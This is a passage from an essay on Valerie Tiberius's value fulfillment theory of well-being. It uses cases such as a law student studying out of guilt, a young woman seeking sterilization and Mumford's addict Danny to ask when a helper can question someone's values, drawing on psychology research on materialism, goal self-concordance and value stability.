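The best reply is that a value can matter a lot in someone's decisions but less in how well her own life goes, though the two often go together. A woman who gives a kidney to a stranger may think the stranger's survival matters far more than her own comfort, without thinking the operation is good for her. In terms of Bob's table, Dahlia might give the climate a weight of 9 when she decides how to spend her time, but only 3 when she judges how her own life is going. She would then be knowingly choosing a less fulfilling life, for a reason she accepts. She could do this without ignoring any of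 her values, because she doesn't think her own good should settle the question.

This reply complicates value fulfillment theory. Tiberius measures a life partly by how important each value is to the person, so she would have to say which kind of importance she means and find a way to determine the second weight without copying it from the first. Dahlia's own view of her life helps somewhat. If someone asks her whether her life is going well and she says "No, but somebody has to do this", she is probably making a sacrifice. If she says that she would be miserable doing anything else, she has probably made a hard choice. She could be wrong about that, because, as the reviewer notes, she might learn to live with herself. The theory can therefore distinguish the two cases in principle, but Dahlia's diary alone would not be enough to tell them apart.

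The answer affects what a friend can say. Dahlia's music and her relationship with her sister suffer either way, but if she knows this and accepts it, the friend has no mistake to point out. He can still ask whether she has noticed how much she has given up, and whether the cause requires all of it. If she is so tired that she will probably quit within two years, devoting less of her life to the cause might be better for the climate as well as for her. She has good reason to listen to that, because it appeals to the value she cares about most.

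### Evidence that some values crowd out others

Psychologists have closely studied one value of this kind, materialism, which they define as a lasting belief in the importance of acquiring money and possessions that convey status. Kasser (2018), in *Materialism and Living Well*, describes it as in relative conflict with personal growth, close relationships and helping others. If that is right, strongly materialistic people should do worse on average, even if many get rich.

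Dittmar, Bond and colleagues (2014), in *The Relationship Between Materialism and Personal Well-Being*, pooled 753 results from 259 separate samples. The average correlation between materialism and well-being was −0.15, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect negative one. After they corrected for imprecise questionnaires, it was −0.19. The relationship is real but modest, and it was strongest for compulsive buying, at −0.44, and only −0.13 for life satisfaction.

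How the researchers measured materialism matters for a helper. The correlation was about −0.08 when they asked only how important money was to people, and about −0.16 when they asked how important it was compared with goals such as relationships and community. Dittmar and colleagues suggest that the comparative questions reflect the goals people have pushed aside. This fits Bob's example, in which work did harm by taking too large a share. But the evidence is mixed, since the comparison made almost no difference when the questions also covered image and status.

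Crowding out is one of several possible explanations for the link between materialism and lower well-being. According to self-determination theory, a theory of motivation, people need to feel competent, have choices in their lives and be close to others, and pursuing money leaves less room for experiences that meet these needs. Dittmar and colleagues tested this in the samples with data on those needs. In the 23 samples with data on closeness, the correlation between materialism and well-being was −0.10, and it shrank to −0.03 once they took closeness into account. Taking competence or choice into account also shrank the correlation, but by less. The result for closeness is what one would expect if materialism harms people partly by crowding out their relationships.

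The link between materialism and unhappiness could also arise if insecure people turned to possessions for comfort. Dittmar and colleagues cite studies in which people who had cold, controlling mothers or who grew up in hardship tended to be more materialistic. Childhood insecurity could make someone both materialistic and unhappy, even if the materialism did no harm. The meta-analysis can't rule this out because it excluded experiments and used only the first set of answers from studies that followed people over time.

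*Breaking the Loop* (Moldes, Zaleskiewicz and Gąsiorowska, 2024) examined people's relationships, which the earlier meta-analysis had left out. It combined 72 studies with 44,376 participants and found a correlation of −0.18 between materialism and measures such as loneliness and satisfaction with relationships. Thirteen of the studies were experiments. In some, researchers drew people's attention to wealth and possessions and then measured how they felt about their relationships. In others, researchers made people feel excluded or secure and then measured their materialism. Both kinds of experiment showed an effect, with no significant difference in size.

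Materialism may damage relationships, and bad relationships may make people more materialistic. Moldes and colleagues describe this as a cycle. The experimental evidence is limited, with only about 1,250 participants in all. Experiments can also only get people to think about money for a short time, so they can't test the effects of valuing money over friends for years.

Crowding out can also mean that a person stops caring about something, rather than failing at something she still cares about. In *The relationship between materialistic values and environmental attitudes and behaviors*, Hurst, Dittmar and colleagues (2013) found a medium-sized association between materialistic values and weaker concern for the environment. A materialist who has never cared about the environment is not failing by his own standards when he neglects it. On value fulfillment theory, a helper can object that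 his love of money damages his other values only if he still holds those values or is likely to adopt them.

Researchers study problems like Bob's as goal conflict. *Does Goal Conflict Necessarily Undermine Wellbeing* defines this as a situation in which pursuing one valuable goal hinders another, or the plans for the two are incompatible. The evidence that such conflict makes people unhappy is weaker than one might expect. Kelly, Mansell and Wood (2015), in *Goal conflict and well-being*, reviewed research on goal conflict and three related states, such as having mixed feelings about a single goal. They concluded that all four were related to well-being, but that the evidence was weakest for goal conflict.

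The University of Exeter's *Goal conflict linked to psychological distress* reports a survey of more than 200 young adults. Those whose goals got in each other's way had more symptoms of anxiety and depression, and so did those with mixed feelings about their goals. But neither predicted that symptoms would get worse over the following month. Conflict could still do harm over a longer period. People who are already anxious or depressed may also see more conflict in their lives than others would.

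Researchers have not settled on one way to study the subject. *Aiming at a Moving Target* (Gorges and Grund, 2017) reviews thirty years of studies and finds that they used different methods and terms. For now, Bob's feeling torn between work and family is poor evidence that he would be better off caring less about either.

### From averages to one person

A helper can infer very little about any particular person from a correlation of −0.15. If materialism and well-being both follow the usual bell curve, about 55 of every 100 people who are more materialistic than average would have below-average well-being, compared with about 45 of every 100 who are less materialistic than average. A helper who assumed that every materialistic friend was doing worse than average would be wrong nearly half the time.

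The correlation also varies widely between groups. After correcting for imprecise questionnaires, Dittmar and colleagues estimate that it would lie between −0.45 and 0.10 in about 80 percent of populations like those in the studies. In one sample of 200 people in Thailand it was strongly positive, at 0.48, though the researchers excluded this sample from later analyses as an outlier. The correlation was weaker, but still negative, among people who worked in or studied fields such as business. Income made no clear difference, although the studies included few very rich or very poor people.

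Even a much stronger correlation would not show a helper whether the watch collector would be better off if he cared less about watches. These studies mostly compare different people at one time, and they show that materialistic people are on average a little worse off than others. If the collector lost interest in watches, he might take up something worse, or miss the other collectors he has got to know.

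The research can suggest where to look. The collector's friend might ask whether he sees less of people than he used to, whether he is in debt, and whether buying a watch still pleases him a week later. If he sees his friends as often as ever and can afford his hobby, the average for materialistic people gives her hardly any reason to question his values. If he has stopped seeing them, she has evidence about him and no longer needs the average. She should then find out whether the collecting or the isolation came first. If he started collecting after his friends moved away, talking him out of it would leave him just as lonely.

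## Values that feelings do not support or that do not last

Unlike the watch collector, who enjoys his watches, some people believe that a thing matters a great deal but feel almost nothing for it. Owen, for example, is in the third year of a law degree. He thinks law is important work and can explain why, but he has never looked forward to a class, and he was relieved when a good firm turned him down. He has his facts right, and the degree leaves him time for everything else he cares about. A friend might still wonder whether law is right for him.

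Value fulfillment theory gives her a reason to wonder, because an appropriate value has to suit the person's emotions and desires. It is less clear what has gone wrong, and the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds two answers in Tiberius's book. One is that Owen doesn't really value law, or values it less than he thinks, and could learn this from his relief at being turned down. The other is that he does value law but will have trouble fulfilling that value, because people meet their aims better when their emotions, desires and judgments work together.

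If Owen never valued law, he would lose little by leaving, and the friend could help him find out what he does care about. If he does value it, he would lose something by leaving, and she might first suggest a kind of law he would like better. To find out which is true, she can ask what he would miss if he stopped. If he says "Telling people I'm going to be a lawyer," that suggests he never valued law. If he talks about the tenants he helped at the student clinic, he probably does value law, or at least that part of it.

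### The ascetic and the depressed person

The reviewer illustrates the difficulty with a strong-willed ascetic, whose feelings rebel against the life she judges best but who keeps them under control. Suppose she has fasted, prayed and lived alone for thirty years, and for most of that time has wanted company and good food. It is hard to deny that she values this way of life when she has given up so much for it. So if the mismatch between her feelings and her judgment matters, it must be because it makes her value harder to fulfill. But she has fulfilled it, using willpower where other people rely on feeling. The theory then seems to imply that her life is going well. The reviewer expects some readers to find this jarring, because her life conflicts with desires and feelings rooted in her nature.

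Tiberius could reply that the ascetic has only partly fulfilled her value. In her paper on helping, Tiberius writes that fulfillment includes keeping up the positive feelings that belong to valuing something, as well as achieving things. By that standard, thirty years of strict fasting without any gladness is an incomplete success. This reply seems right, but it makes feeling a part of fulfillment and not only a help towards it. That brings Tiberius close to the reviewer's alternative, on which our feelings are the basis of our values and value fulfillment matters because our values express our emotional nature.

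A helper can leave that dispute open, but she has to be careful about which feelings she counts. The ascetic may hate being hungry and love God. Similarly, *Goals, Congruence, and Positive Well-Being* (Sheldon and Kasser, 2001) describes a father who doesn't enjoy changing his baby's diaper but does it wholeheartedly because he cares about the baby and believes in hygiene. A helper who looked only at enjoyment would question the values of most parents of small children. She should ask how the ascetic feels about the purpose of the fasting. The ascetic's feelings support the value if prayer brings her peace or she would grieve over a broken vow, but not if she feels nothing for her whole way of life and continues only because she would be ashamed to stop.

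Severe depression raises a different problem, since a depressed person may value nothing. Tiberius says that such a person's life goes badly, but the reviewer doubts that value fulfillment theory allows this. Someone who truly cares about nothing doesn't care about that either, and so has no value that is going unfulfilled. Under the theory, Tiberius can deny that the person's life is going well, but to call it bad she seems to need a standard from outside the person's own outlook. The reviewer suggests that the person's emotional nature goes unfulfilled, since it arguably includes a need to care about something.

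Tiberius could also give another answer, because her theory looks at lives over time. A teacher who loved her pupils and her garden before she fell ill, and who will probably love them again, has values that the illness is stopping her from fulfilling. This answer works for the many people whose depression comes in episodes, but not for someone who has never cared about anything and never will. For that person, the reviewer's suggestion is more convincing.

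Depression also limits what a helper can infer from missing feelings. If the teacher says while depressed that she never really liked children, it would be sensible for a friend to check whether she has lost interest in everything before drawing conclusions about her values. Owen is bored by law but will talk for an hour about the boat he is restoring, so his boredom is evidence about how much he values law. The teacher also feels nothing for her garden, her food or her sister. Her indifference to teaching is therefore a sign of depression, and she needs treatment more than she needs anyone to question her career.

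### Goals pursued from guilt

Owen may have a feeling about law after all, since he would feel terrible if he let his parents down. Tiberius doesn't explain in detail how emotion, desire and judgment can diverge in this way. Fabian (2022), in *A psychological-enriched version of Tiberius' value-fulfillment theory of wellbeing*, tries to explain this by combining the theory with several psychological theories of the self. He argues that they help to explain how people identify, refine and affirm their appropriate values.

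Self-discrepancy theory compares the person someone is with the person he would ideally like to be and the person he thinks he ought to be. *Self-discrepancy, Depression, Anxiety, and Psychological Well-Being* (Schlechter, Hellmann and Morina, 2022) summarizes the theory as saying that falling short of the ideal is related to low mood, and falling short of the "ought" to anxiety. So if a bad exam makes Owen anxious but never disappointed, he may see law more as something he owes people than as part of who he hopes to become. This is only a hint, since people who love their work also get anxious about it. Disappointment is not a bad sign either, since it is part of caring about something.

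Self-determination theory, which Fabian also uses, sorts motives by how far a person has made them his own. Sheldon and Kasser's father might change the diaper to avoid a scolding from his wife, to avoid feeling bad about himself, or because he cares about the baby. Psychologists call the second motive "introjected" and the third "identified". A person can also do something because he enjoys it. Tiberius has worked on joining her theory to psychology. Her 2022 article with the psychologist Colin DeYoung, which she summarizes in *Books & Papers*, describes well-being as the fulfillment of psychologically integrated values.

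Kennon Sheldon and Andrew Elliot used these distinctions in *Goal striving, need satisfaction, and longitudinal well-being* (1999), which calls a goal "self-concordant" if it is consistent with the person's developing interests and core values. To measure this, researchers ask people to rate four reasons for pursuing a goal. In *Improving disease management of patients with inflammatory bowel disease*, patients rated these reasons on a seven-point scale: somebody else wanted it, they would feel "ashamed, guilty, or anxious" otherwise, they really believed the goal was important, and it would be enjoyable. The score is the sum of the importance and enjoyment ratings minus the sum of the outside pressure and guilt ratings.

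Suppose Owen gives 6 to his parents' wishes, 6 to guilt, 5 to importance and 2 to enjoyment. His score is 7 − 12, or −5. A classmate who answers 2, 2, 6 and 3 scores 9 − 4, or 5, though she enjoys law only slightly more than he does. Most of the difference comes from the pressure on Owen. A friend would learn more from the four separate answers than from the single score, which can mislead. A student who gives 7 to every reason scores 0, and so does one who gives 1 to every reason, although the first has strong reasons of both kinds and the second has barely any reason to study law.

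*Study Sheldon & Elliot (1999)*, an entry in the World Database of Happiness, describes an early use of the measure in which 169 American students listed ten things they were typically trying to do and rated their reasons. Their average score was 3.89, with a standard deviation of 3.47. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 13% of the students were pursuing their goals more from pressure than from conviction or enjoyment. Owen's position is therefore not rare, even among goals that people choose for themselves.

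In Sheldon and Elliot's model, people put more sustained effort into self-concordant goals, are more likely to reach them as a result, and gain more well-being when they do. Sheldon and Kasser review a series of studies that support the model. But guilt can also keep people going. *Student Motivation and Associated Outcomes*, a meta-analysis of 344 samples with 223,209 participants, found that enjoyment was associated with success and well-being. Conviction was particularly strongly associated with persistence, which may be how the ascetic lasted thirty years. Motives such as guilt and protecting one's self-image were also associated with persistence, but also with signs of poorer well-being. These are correlations, and unhappy students may simply feel guiltier. Still, they suggest that Owen could finish his degree on guilt alone, and that finishing it would not show law suits him.

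People's reasons can also change while the goal stays the same. In Sheldon and Kasser's study of adults in Missouri aged 18 to 85, older people pursued their goals less out of guilt and more out of conviction than younger people did, but the two did not differ in enjoyment or outside pressure. The study compared people of different ages at one time, so the older ones may just have grown up differently. But people clearly can adopt a goal that somebody else gave them, as *Self-Regulatory Responses to Unattainable Goals* points out about athletes and their coaches.

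A friend who learns that Owen studies law out of guilt can't yet conclude that law is the wrong value for him. She could ask whether he would stay if his parents told him tomorrow that they would be just as proud of him as a boatbuilder. If he would leave at once, he is staying only out of guilt. If he would stay, she might help him worry less about his parents without questioning his commitment to law.

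### Enthusiasms, moods and age

Feelings that strongly support a value today can be gone next year. Tom comes home from a ten-day retreat determined to sell his flat and enter a monastery. Priya loves teaching most weeks, but in bad weeks she says it is pointless and she should have gone into business. Hannah, who is 24, has never wanted children, and her aunt tells her she will feel differently at 35. All three might change their minds, but a helper would need different evidence about each.

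Tom does not yet have a value in Tiberius's sense, because valuing requires a fairly stable motivation. He may be about to acquire one, since most lasting commitments start as enthusiasms and at first feel much like those that fade. His friend can't tell by examining him more closely whether this one will last. Without telling him that his feelings are shallow, she can suggest that he spend a month at the monastery and keep the flat. If he is still keen in the spring, she will have some evidence that his enthusiasm is lasting.

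A helper must not assume that any one mood shows what Priya really values. Even the good weeks can mislead, because some people take up grand plans only when they are elated and can't understand them afterwards. Her actions in the bad weeks are better evidence than what she says in them. If she still prepares her lessons, and is sorry when she has been short with a pupil, her commitment to teaching has survived the mood. If she stops caring about the pupils every time her spirits drop, the value has weak support. In either case, her friend should raise the subject in an ordinary week, because in a bad one Priya might agree to anything.

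Hannah's feelings are long-standing and steady. Her aunt is making a prediction, and the evidence for it has to come from other people's lives because Hannah hasn't reached 35.

Whether a value lasts matters because success counts as fulfillment only if the person still cares about it. Someone who qualifies as a surgeon a year after losing interest in surgery no longer does. How long a value needs to last therefore depends on what the person has to do to fulfill it. Suppose someone has a 10 percent chance each year of losing interest in something. The chance that her interest lasts five years is 59 percent, and the chance that it lasts ten is 35 percent. This risk is no objection to learning the ukulele, but it is a serious objection to ten years of medical training, unless she would value the training for itself or could use it for something else.

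A short-lived interest can also be good for someone while it lasts. In a nine-day diary study of 184 people, Hanel et al. found that those who managed to act on their self-direction values reported better well-being the next day. The study concerned general values that people probably hold for years, but it shows that some of the benefit comes quickly. A friend has little reason to question a harmless summer craze just because it will be over by autumn.

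Tiberius adds that a person's values can be too stable. For example, a mother who built her days around being needed by her children might still phone them each morning, now that they are in their thirties, to ask whether they have eaten. They don't answer. She has held on to the value so firmly that she can no longer fulfill it. She would be more fulfilled if she had let it change into enjoying her children as adults. Tiberius calls the right amount of stability a difficult practical question and gives no formula for it. But a helper who treats every change of mind as a fault will push people to keep values that no longer fit their lives.

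### How much people's values change

Psychologists study the stability of values by giving the same people the same questionnaire years apart. They check whether the average answer has changed and whether individuals still rank in the same order. Either can change without the other. For example, everybody might care a little more about security at 40 than at 20, while those who cared most about it at 20 still care most.

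*Stability and Change of Basic Personal Values in Early Adulthood* (Vecchione and colleagues, 2016) followed 270 young Italians from about age 20 to 28 and found considerable stability in their values, with some change in the averages. *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood* (Milfont, Milojev and Sibley, 2016) studied nearly 4,000 New Zealanders over three years, and again participants largely kept their positions relative to one another.

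Many people can change their values even when values are fairly stable overall. If people's answers at 20 and at 28 had a correlation of 0.6, which would count as fairly high, then on the usual bell-curve assumptions about 70 of every 100 people who began in the top half on some value would still be there at 28. A helper who predicted that a particular 20-year-old in that half would keep the value would usually be right, but she should not be very confident.

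These questionnaires ask about broad ideals such as security, independence and helping others. Someone could leave law for carpentry, lose her faith and move abroad between the ages of 20 and 28, yet give identical answers at both ages. The studies are therefore better evidence about core values than about specifications. Tiberius also expects core values to last, partly because they are abstract enough for people to fulfill them in different ways. Most of the changes that worry helpers, however, are in the specifications.

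People are also not very good at predicting how they will change. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 how much their personality, values and preferences had changed in the past ten years, or how much they expected them to change in the next ten. At every age, people reported more change over the past decade than people ten years younger expected over the next. Some may have exaggerated how much they had changed, since few of us remember accurately what we valued a decade ago. But the result gives both Hannah and her aunt some reason to doubt their certainty, since the aunt is equally sure that her own views have settled for good.

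### A young adult who asks for sterilization

Suppose Hannah asks her doctor to sterilize her. She has no false belief for him to correct, and her not wanting children doesn't harm anything else she cares about. His only worry is that she will change her mind after an operation that surgeons can't reliably undo.

The best-known figures on regret come from the US Collaborative Review of Sterilization (CREST), which enrolled women who were sterilized between 1978 and 1987. *Poststerilization Regret* (Hillis et al., 1999) analyzed the answers of 11,232 of them. It estimated that 20.3 percent of those sterilized at 30 or younger would express regret within 14 years, compared with 5.9 percent of those sterilized when they were over 30. A second CREST analysis (Schmidt et al., 2000) is more worrying for someone of Hannah's age. About 40 percent of the women sterilized at ages 18 to 24 had asked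 for information about reversal within 14 years. Asking for information is a weaker sign than regret, but it suggests that many of them were having second thoughts.

*Risk of Sterilization Regret and Age* (Danvers and Evans, 2022) reports newer, lower figures from a national survey of American women from 2015 to 2019. Among women sterilized at ages 21 to 30, 12.6 percent reported regret, compared with 6.7 percent of those sterilized when older. The survey measured each woman's regret only once, while the CREST figures are cumulative over 14 years, so the difference doesn't prove that regret has become rarer.

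A doctor who knew only Hannah's age might put her risk of regret at one in five. But Hillis and colleagues also found that only 6.3 percent of women who had never had a child expressed regret. Hannah is both young and childless, and the doctor can't tell from these figures which group she resembles more. The childless women in CREST may have been older than Hannah, and they may have been unusually determined, since many doctors at the time were reluctant to operate on them. Most of the young women who came to regret it already had children. Some had perhaps decided soon after a difficult birth, or later wanted a child with a new partner. Hannah's reasons are different, so their regret is weak evidence of how she will feel.

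Facts about the individual patient, which the doctor can learn only by talking to her, can matter more than her age. In another CREST paper, Jamieson and colleagues (2002) found that women who had reported substantial conflict with their husbands or partners before the operation were more than three times as likely to regret it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 20 percent of young patients will regret the operation. Suppose also that 60 percent of those who won't regret it have felt the same way for years and are under no pressure, but only 20 percent of those who will regret it fit that description. Among 100 patients, 48 of the 80 who won't regret it fit the description, and so do 4 of the 20 who will. If Hannah fits it, her risk is 4 in 52, or about 8 percent. For a patient whose partner is pushing her into the operation, similar reasoning could put the risk at 50 percent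 or more.

Some direct evidence about people like Hannah comes from Neal and Neal (2022), who surveyed about 1,500 adults in Michigan and found that more than one in five did not want children. Many said they had decided in their teens or twenties, and the women who had decided in their teens were, on average, close to 40 when surveyed. This shows that an early decision can last, but not how often one does, because anyone who decided at 17 and changed her mind at 30 no longer counted as a person who did not want children.

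Regret is also an imperfect sign that someone chose badly. A woman may regret sterilization on some days and be glad of it on others. Refusing her the operation can also lead to regret, and a child is at least as permanent as sterilization. In two Polish surveys of young parents, Piotrowski (2021) found that 13.6 percent and 10.7 percent would choose not to have children if they could decide again. These percentages are not closely comparable with those in the sterilization studies, which asked different questions. But a doctor who considers only the regret that might follow the operation overlooks the regret that might follow a refusal.

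Hannah's aunt also argues that Hannah would love a child once she had one, which is probably true. Tiberius observes that people's values change profoundly when they become parents. But having the child causes this change, so it doesn't show that Hannah's present value is unstable. Similarly, Tom's present lack of interest in golf isn't unstable just because he would come to like golf after five years at a golf club. If Hannah never has children, she may never have the feelings her aunt predicts.

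The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists takes a similar position in *Sterilization of Women* (2017). It considers sterilization ethically permissible for young women who have no children and don't want any, and tells doctors that such a request should not automatically lead to a mental health consultation. It acknowledges that doctors want to spare patients regret, but warns them against paternalism. It advises doctors to ask what the patient wants for her reproductive life and whether anyone is pressuring her. They should also make sure she understands that the operation is permanent, that some people regret it, and that the alternatives include vasectomy for a male partner and long-acting reversible methods that work about as well.

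Most of those questions concern Hannah's knowledge and freedom and don't require her to defend her wish. The doctor can tell her the regret rates as a fact she may want to consider, and he can ask how long she has felt this way. If she has felt it since her teens, through several relationships, her age gives him very little reason to question the value itself. If she decided last month after a bad break-up, he has a good reason to suggest a reversible method for now, and he would have the same reason if she were 38.

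### When asking changes the answer

Suppose the doctor asks Hannah why she doesn't want children. She mentions money, sleep and the state of the world, then hesitates and says that perhaps those aren't very good reasons. The question itself may have caused her hesitation, so it doesn't prove that she was never sure. Tiberius takes this kind of risk seriously, and discussed the dangers of too much introspection in the On Wisdom podcast episode *Dangerous Reflections (with Valerie Tiberius)* (2018).

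The psychologist Timothy Wilson and his colleagues have tested what happens when people analyze their reasons for liking something. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Wilson and Schooler had students taste and rate five strawberry jams. Some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating them. The other students' ratings agreed fairly well with those of expert tasters, with an average correlation of 0.55, compared with only 0.11 for the students who wrote down their reasons. In a later experiment, students chose a poster to take home. Those who had analyzed their reasons tended to choose differently from the others, and a few weeks later they were less satisfied with their posters.

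Wilson's explanation is that people don't have full access to the causes of their feelings. When someone asks for reasons, they give the ones that come to mind and are easy to put into words, then adjust their opinion to match. A student can easily say that a jam is lumpy, but may find it hard to say why it tastes good. Wilson and Kraft (1993), in *Why Do I Love Thee?*, found the same pattern when they asked people to analyze why their relationship with a dating partner was going as it was. People became more positive about the relationship if their reasons happened to be favorable, and more negative if they were unfavorable.

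*Values as Truisms* (Maio and Olson, 1998) proposes that values are especially vulnerable to change because most people share them and hardly anyone asks for a defense of them. A person who has never had to argue for equality or helpfulness may feel strongly about it but have few reasons for it. In Maio and Olson's experiments, people who analyzed their reasons for such values changed their ratings of them afterwards. The analysis had less effect when the experimenters first helped people think of supporting arguments.

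The original experiments were mostly small and used students, and agreement with expert tasters is an odd measure of whether someone knows what jam he likes. Large, preregistered replications of these designs are hard to find. However, Nordgren and Dijksterhuis (2009) found in a series of studies that deliberating made people's judgments of the same things less consistent from one occasion to the next. A related, bolder claim, that people make better complex choices when distracted than when deliberating, has held up poorly. Nieuwenstein and colleagues (2015) tested it with 399 people and found no benefit from distraction. So a helper has no good reason to tell people not to think about their lives.

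For values, some independent support comes from Blankenship, Wegener and Murray (2012), who found that people's views on affirmative action changed more after a message attacking equality than after the same message aimed at affirmative action itself. Readers of the attack on equality became less confident in that value, apparently because they had few defenses ready. But questioning doesn't always weaken a value. In a study by Maio and colleagues (2001), people who had thought of reasons for equality or helpfulness behaved more in line with those values afterwards.

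A helper should conclude from these experiments only that a change of mind during or soon after a conversation is poor evidence that the value was unstable beforehand. Hannah may have hesitated because she had never needed to put her reasons into words. Liam, too, might lose confidence in his fiancé for an evening if a friend asked him to justify the engagement and he could think only of practical reasons. That wouldn't prove that he had doubts all along. Owen can argue very well for a career in law, but a fluent defense doesn't prove that a value is secure either.

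A helper can reduce the problem by asking about particular occasions before asking for reasons. Hannah could describe how she feels after a day with her nephews, or how she felt when she thought she might be pregnant. These answers are closer to the feelings that support the value, and she can give them without having to build a case on the spot. If she wavers, the helper can wait a few weeks and ask again without adding new arguments. If she has returned to her old view, the first conversation probably just unsettled her for a while. If the doubt has grown and she can connect it with things she has felt before, she may have learned something about herself. Values that people have already had to defend, such as those of a vegetarian in a family of farmers, should change less under questioning, and a helper can take any change in them more seriously.

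## Values with none of these faults

If Hannah's wish to have no children is well informed and passes the three tests of an appropriate value, value fulfillment theory gives her doctor no reason to question it for her sake. Few people will object to that, since many people live good lives without children. People are more likely to object to the same conclusion about a pointless or degrading value that is just as informed, wholehearted and lasting.

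### The grass-counter and the contented slave

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls imagined an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in parks and on well-kept lawns. The man earns his living by solving hard mathematical problems. *The Elements of Well-Being* discusses him alongside people who want a saucer of mud, or want to turn on as many radios as possible. If they want these things for their own sake, getting them doesn't seem to benefit them at all. This counts against the view that a person's good is getting what she wants, and it leads some philosophers to an objective list theory instead.

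Rawls himself accepted that counting grass could be this man's good. He thought we would first look for some other explanation, such as an early aversion to other people. But if it is the man's nature to enjoy counting grass and nothing else, and there is no feasible way to change him, then a sensible plan for his life will centre on that activity.

According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Tiberius also concedes that a grass-counter's life could go well under certain conditions, but she denies that it must, because her theory leaves room to criticize values from within. The conditions are hard to meet, since almost anyone who spent her days counting grass would miss her friends and grow bored. A person who missed nothing would have to lack needs the rest of us have, and we may pity her partly because we imagine ourselves in her place.

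A friend might still think that the grass-counter would do better to care about more things. Whether value fulfillment theory supports the friend depends on whether it measures total fulfillment or the proportion of her values, by weight, that she fulfills. Suppose, using invented scores like the ones for Bob, that counting grass has a weight of 3 and she fulfills it completely, for a total of 3. Now suppose she comes to value friendship (weight 3) and singing (weight 2) as well, and fulfills grass-counting at 0.7, friendship at 0.6 and singing at 0.5. Her total rises to 4.9, but the proportion falls from 100 percent to 61 percent.

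Tiberius writes that the best life for someone is the one with the most value fulfillment she can get, given her personality and environment. That favours judging a life by its total fulfillment. So if the grass-counter hums while she counts, a friend has some reason to invite her to a choir. But almost everyone could care about one more thing, and it would be absurd to fault Hannah for never having tried fishing. The possibility of a new value is a reason to offer it, but only a weak reason to doubt someone's existing values. If nothing else could ever interest the grass-counter, as in Rawls's version, the friend has neither reason.

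The same review discusses a slave who is happy with her life because she has adapted to it. Here too, Tiberius concedes that the life could go well for her under certain conditions, but slavery makes those conditions hard to meet. Her owner can take away anything she cares about, for instance by selling her husband, so her fulfillment is never secure. She may also be pretending to be content because complaining is dangerous.

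Still, a slave with a mild owner might get everything she values until she dies. Tiberius might have to say that this woman's life went well for her, but would not have to say that anyone was entitled to own her. Slavery wrongs people whether or not it makes them unhappy. Someone who can free this woman doesn't first have to prove that her values are mistaken.

### Mumford's objection

James Mumford, a writer who used to teach ethics at the University of Virginia, thinks subjectivism gets friendship wrong. In an essay in the magazine Comment, he attacks the popular idea that a good friend helps you reach whatever goals you have already chosen, and he treats Tiberius's book as a philosophical version of that idea. Mumford holds that we discover values rather than create them. He thinks some ways of living are bad no matter who prefers them, and that a friend who sees you living in one of them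 should tell you. He makes a related complaint about nonjudgmental therapy in *Therapy Beyond Good and Evil*, published in The New Atlantis. The piece opens with a psychologist leading a "values-clarification exercise" in a London psychiatric hospital where Mumford was a patient.

One of Mumford's examples is his own past. He used to work all the time, even on Christmas Day, and told himself the cause was worth it. He now thinks the work was an addiction that hurt his family and was bad for him. Another example is Danny, who is 22 and gets drunk and high as often as he can. Danny craves "peak experiences" and says everyone is doing it. Drugs numb the pain of his childhood and make him feel free, and he won't admit that he is addicted. Mumford says that getting wrecked really is Danny's chief value. If a friend is committed to helping Danny fulfill that value, on what grounds could the friend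 suggest rehab?

The obvious answer is for the friend to look past what Danny wants now to what he would want if he understood his situation better. Mumford finds versions of this answer in the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick and in Tiberius. Mumford replies with a point from Robert Adams's book *Finite and Infinite Goods*. Adams says that when someone tells you that you would want a thing if you knew better, she is recommending it "on the basis of supposedly superior wisdom" rather than appealing to your preferences.

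Mumford applies this to a troubled marriage. A friend tells a husband that deep down he wants to keep his vows. He looks for that desire and can't find it. If she keeps insisting, Mumford thinks, she is recommending fidelity because she herself believes it is good, while claiming to describe what he wants.

Mumford's alternative is to challenge people openly without forcing them to change. He imagines a father who is always at work, out with friends or fighting for social justice, until his wife chains him to the kitchen wall. The father now sees his children all day, but he is no better a parent, because he has to take up that part of his life himself. Mumford also says that a friend who challenges you is not placing herself above you, because the same standard of goodness applies to both of you and neither of you invented it.

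### What a subjectivist can say about Danny

Mumford's description of Danny contains several reasons for rehab that Danny could accept. He is mistaken in denying that he is addicted. He takes drugs to feel free, and addiction will leave him less free. If he is also trying to numb old pain, treatment may relieve it for longer than drugs do. Mumford also says that Danny sees getting wrecked as the best way to have peak experiences, so getting wrecked looks less like a core value than a specification of one, as novels were for Jane. His friend could ask what else has made him feel that way.

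Drugs may also ruin the health that Danny needs for anything he will ever care about. Tiberius names drug addiction as a case in which a helper may have to ignore or even override what someone values, because it endangers her health or life. So Mumford is wrong to think that a subjectivist has no ground for suggesting rehab. Mumford also doesn't need objective values to explain what was wrong with his own overwork, because he presumably loved his children at the time, and a friend could have told him that he was neglecting them.

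A helper who says "you would want this if you knew better" may be making a prediction, or she may be disguising her own opinion, as Adams charges. One way to tell is to ask what would make her take it back. Danny's friend can predict that after a year without drugs he will be glad he stopped. If he stops for a year and is still miserable, she has to admit that she may have been wrong. In the marriage example, the husband has already said that he no longer wants to keep his vows, and the friend just repeats that he does, so Adams's charge fits her. She would be more honest if she said that she thinks people should keep their vows and let him argue with that.

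This is a good argument for candour, but it doesn't show that objectivism is true. An objectivist friend relies on her own judgment about what is good at least as much as a subjectivist does; she is just more open about it.

A different Danny would be a much harder case for Tiberius. Suppose he knows he is an addict and knows what usually happens to addicts. He has no plans that drugs could spoil. When he is sober he says, calmly and year after year, that he would rather have ten wild years than fifty quiet ones. His friend can't object just that he will die young, since Tiberius accepts that longer fulfillment is not always better. She could predict that he will care about other things at 35, and she may well be right. But Hannah's aunt made the same kind of prediction, and the friend needs something about Danny himself to support hers, such as the afternoons he spends teaching his niece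 to skateboard.

If a friend finds none of these faults in Danny's values, value fulfillment theory gives her nothing to criticize in them. An objectivist can still tell this version of Danny that he is wasting his life. Many people will agree with the objectivist, and Tiberius can't, which is a real weakness of her view. Addicts like this must be rare, though, because addiction usually destroys something the addict cares about, so a friend who thinks she has met one should probably look again.

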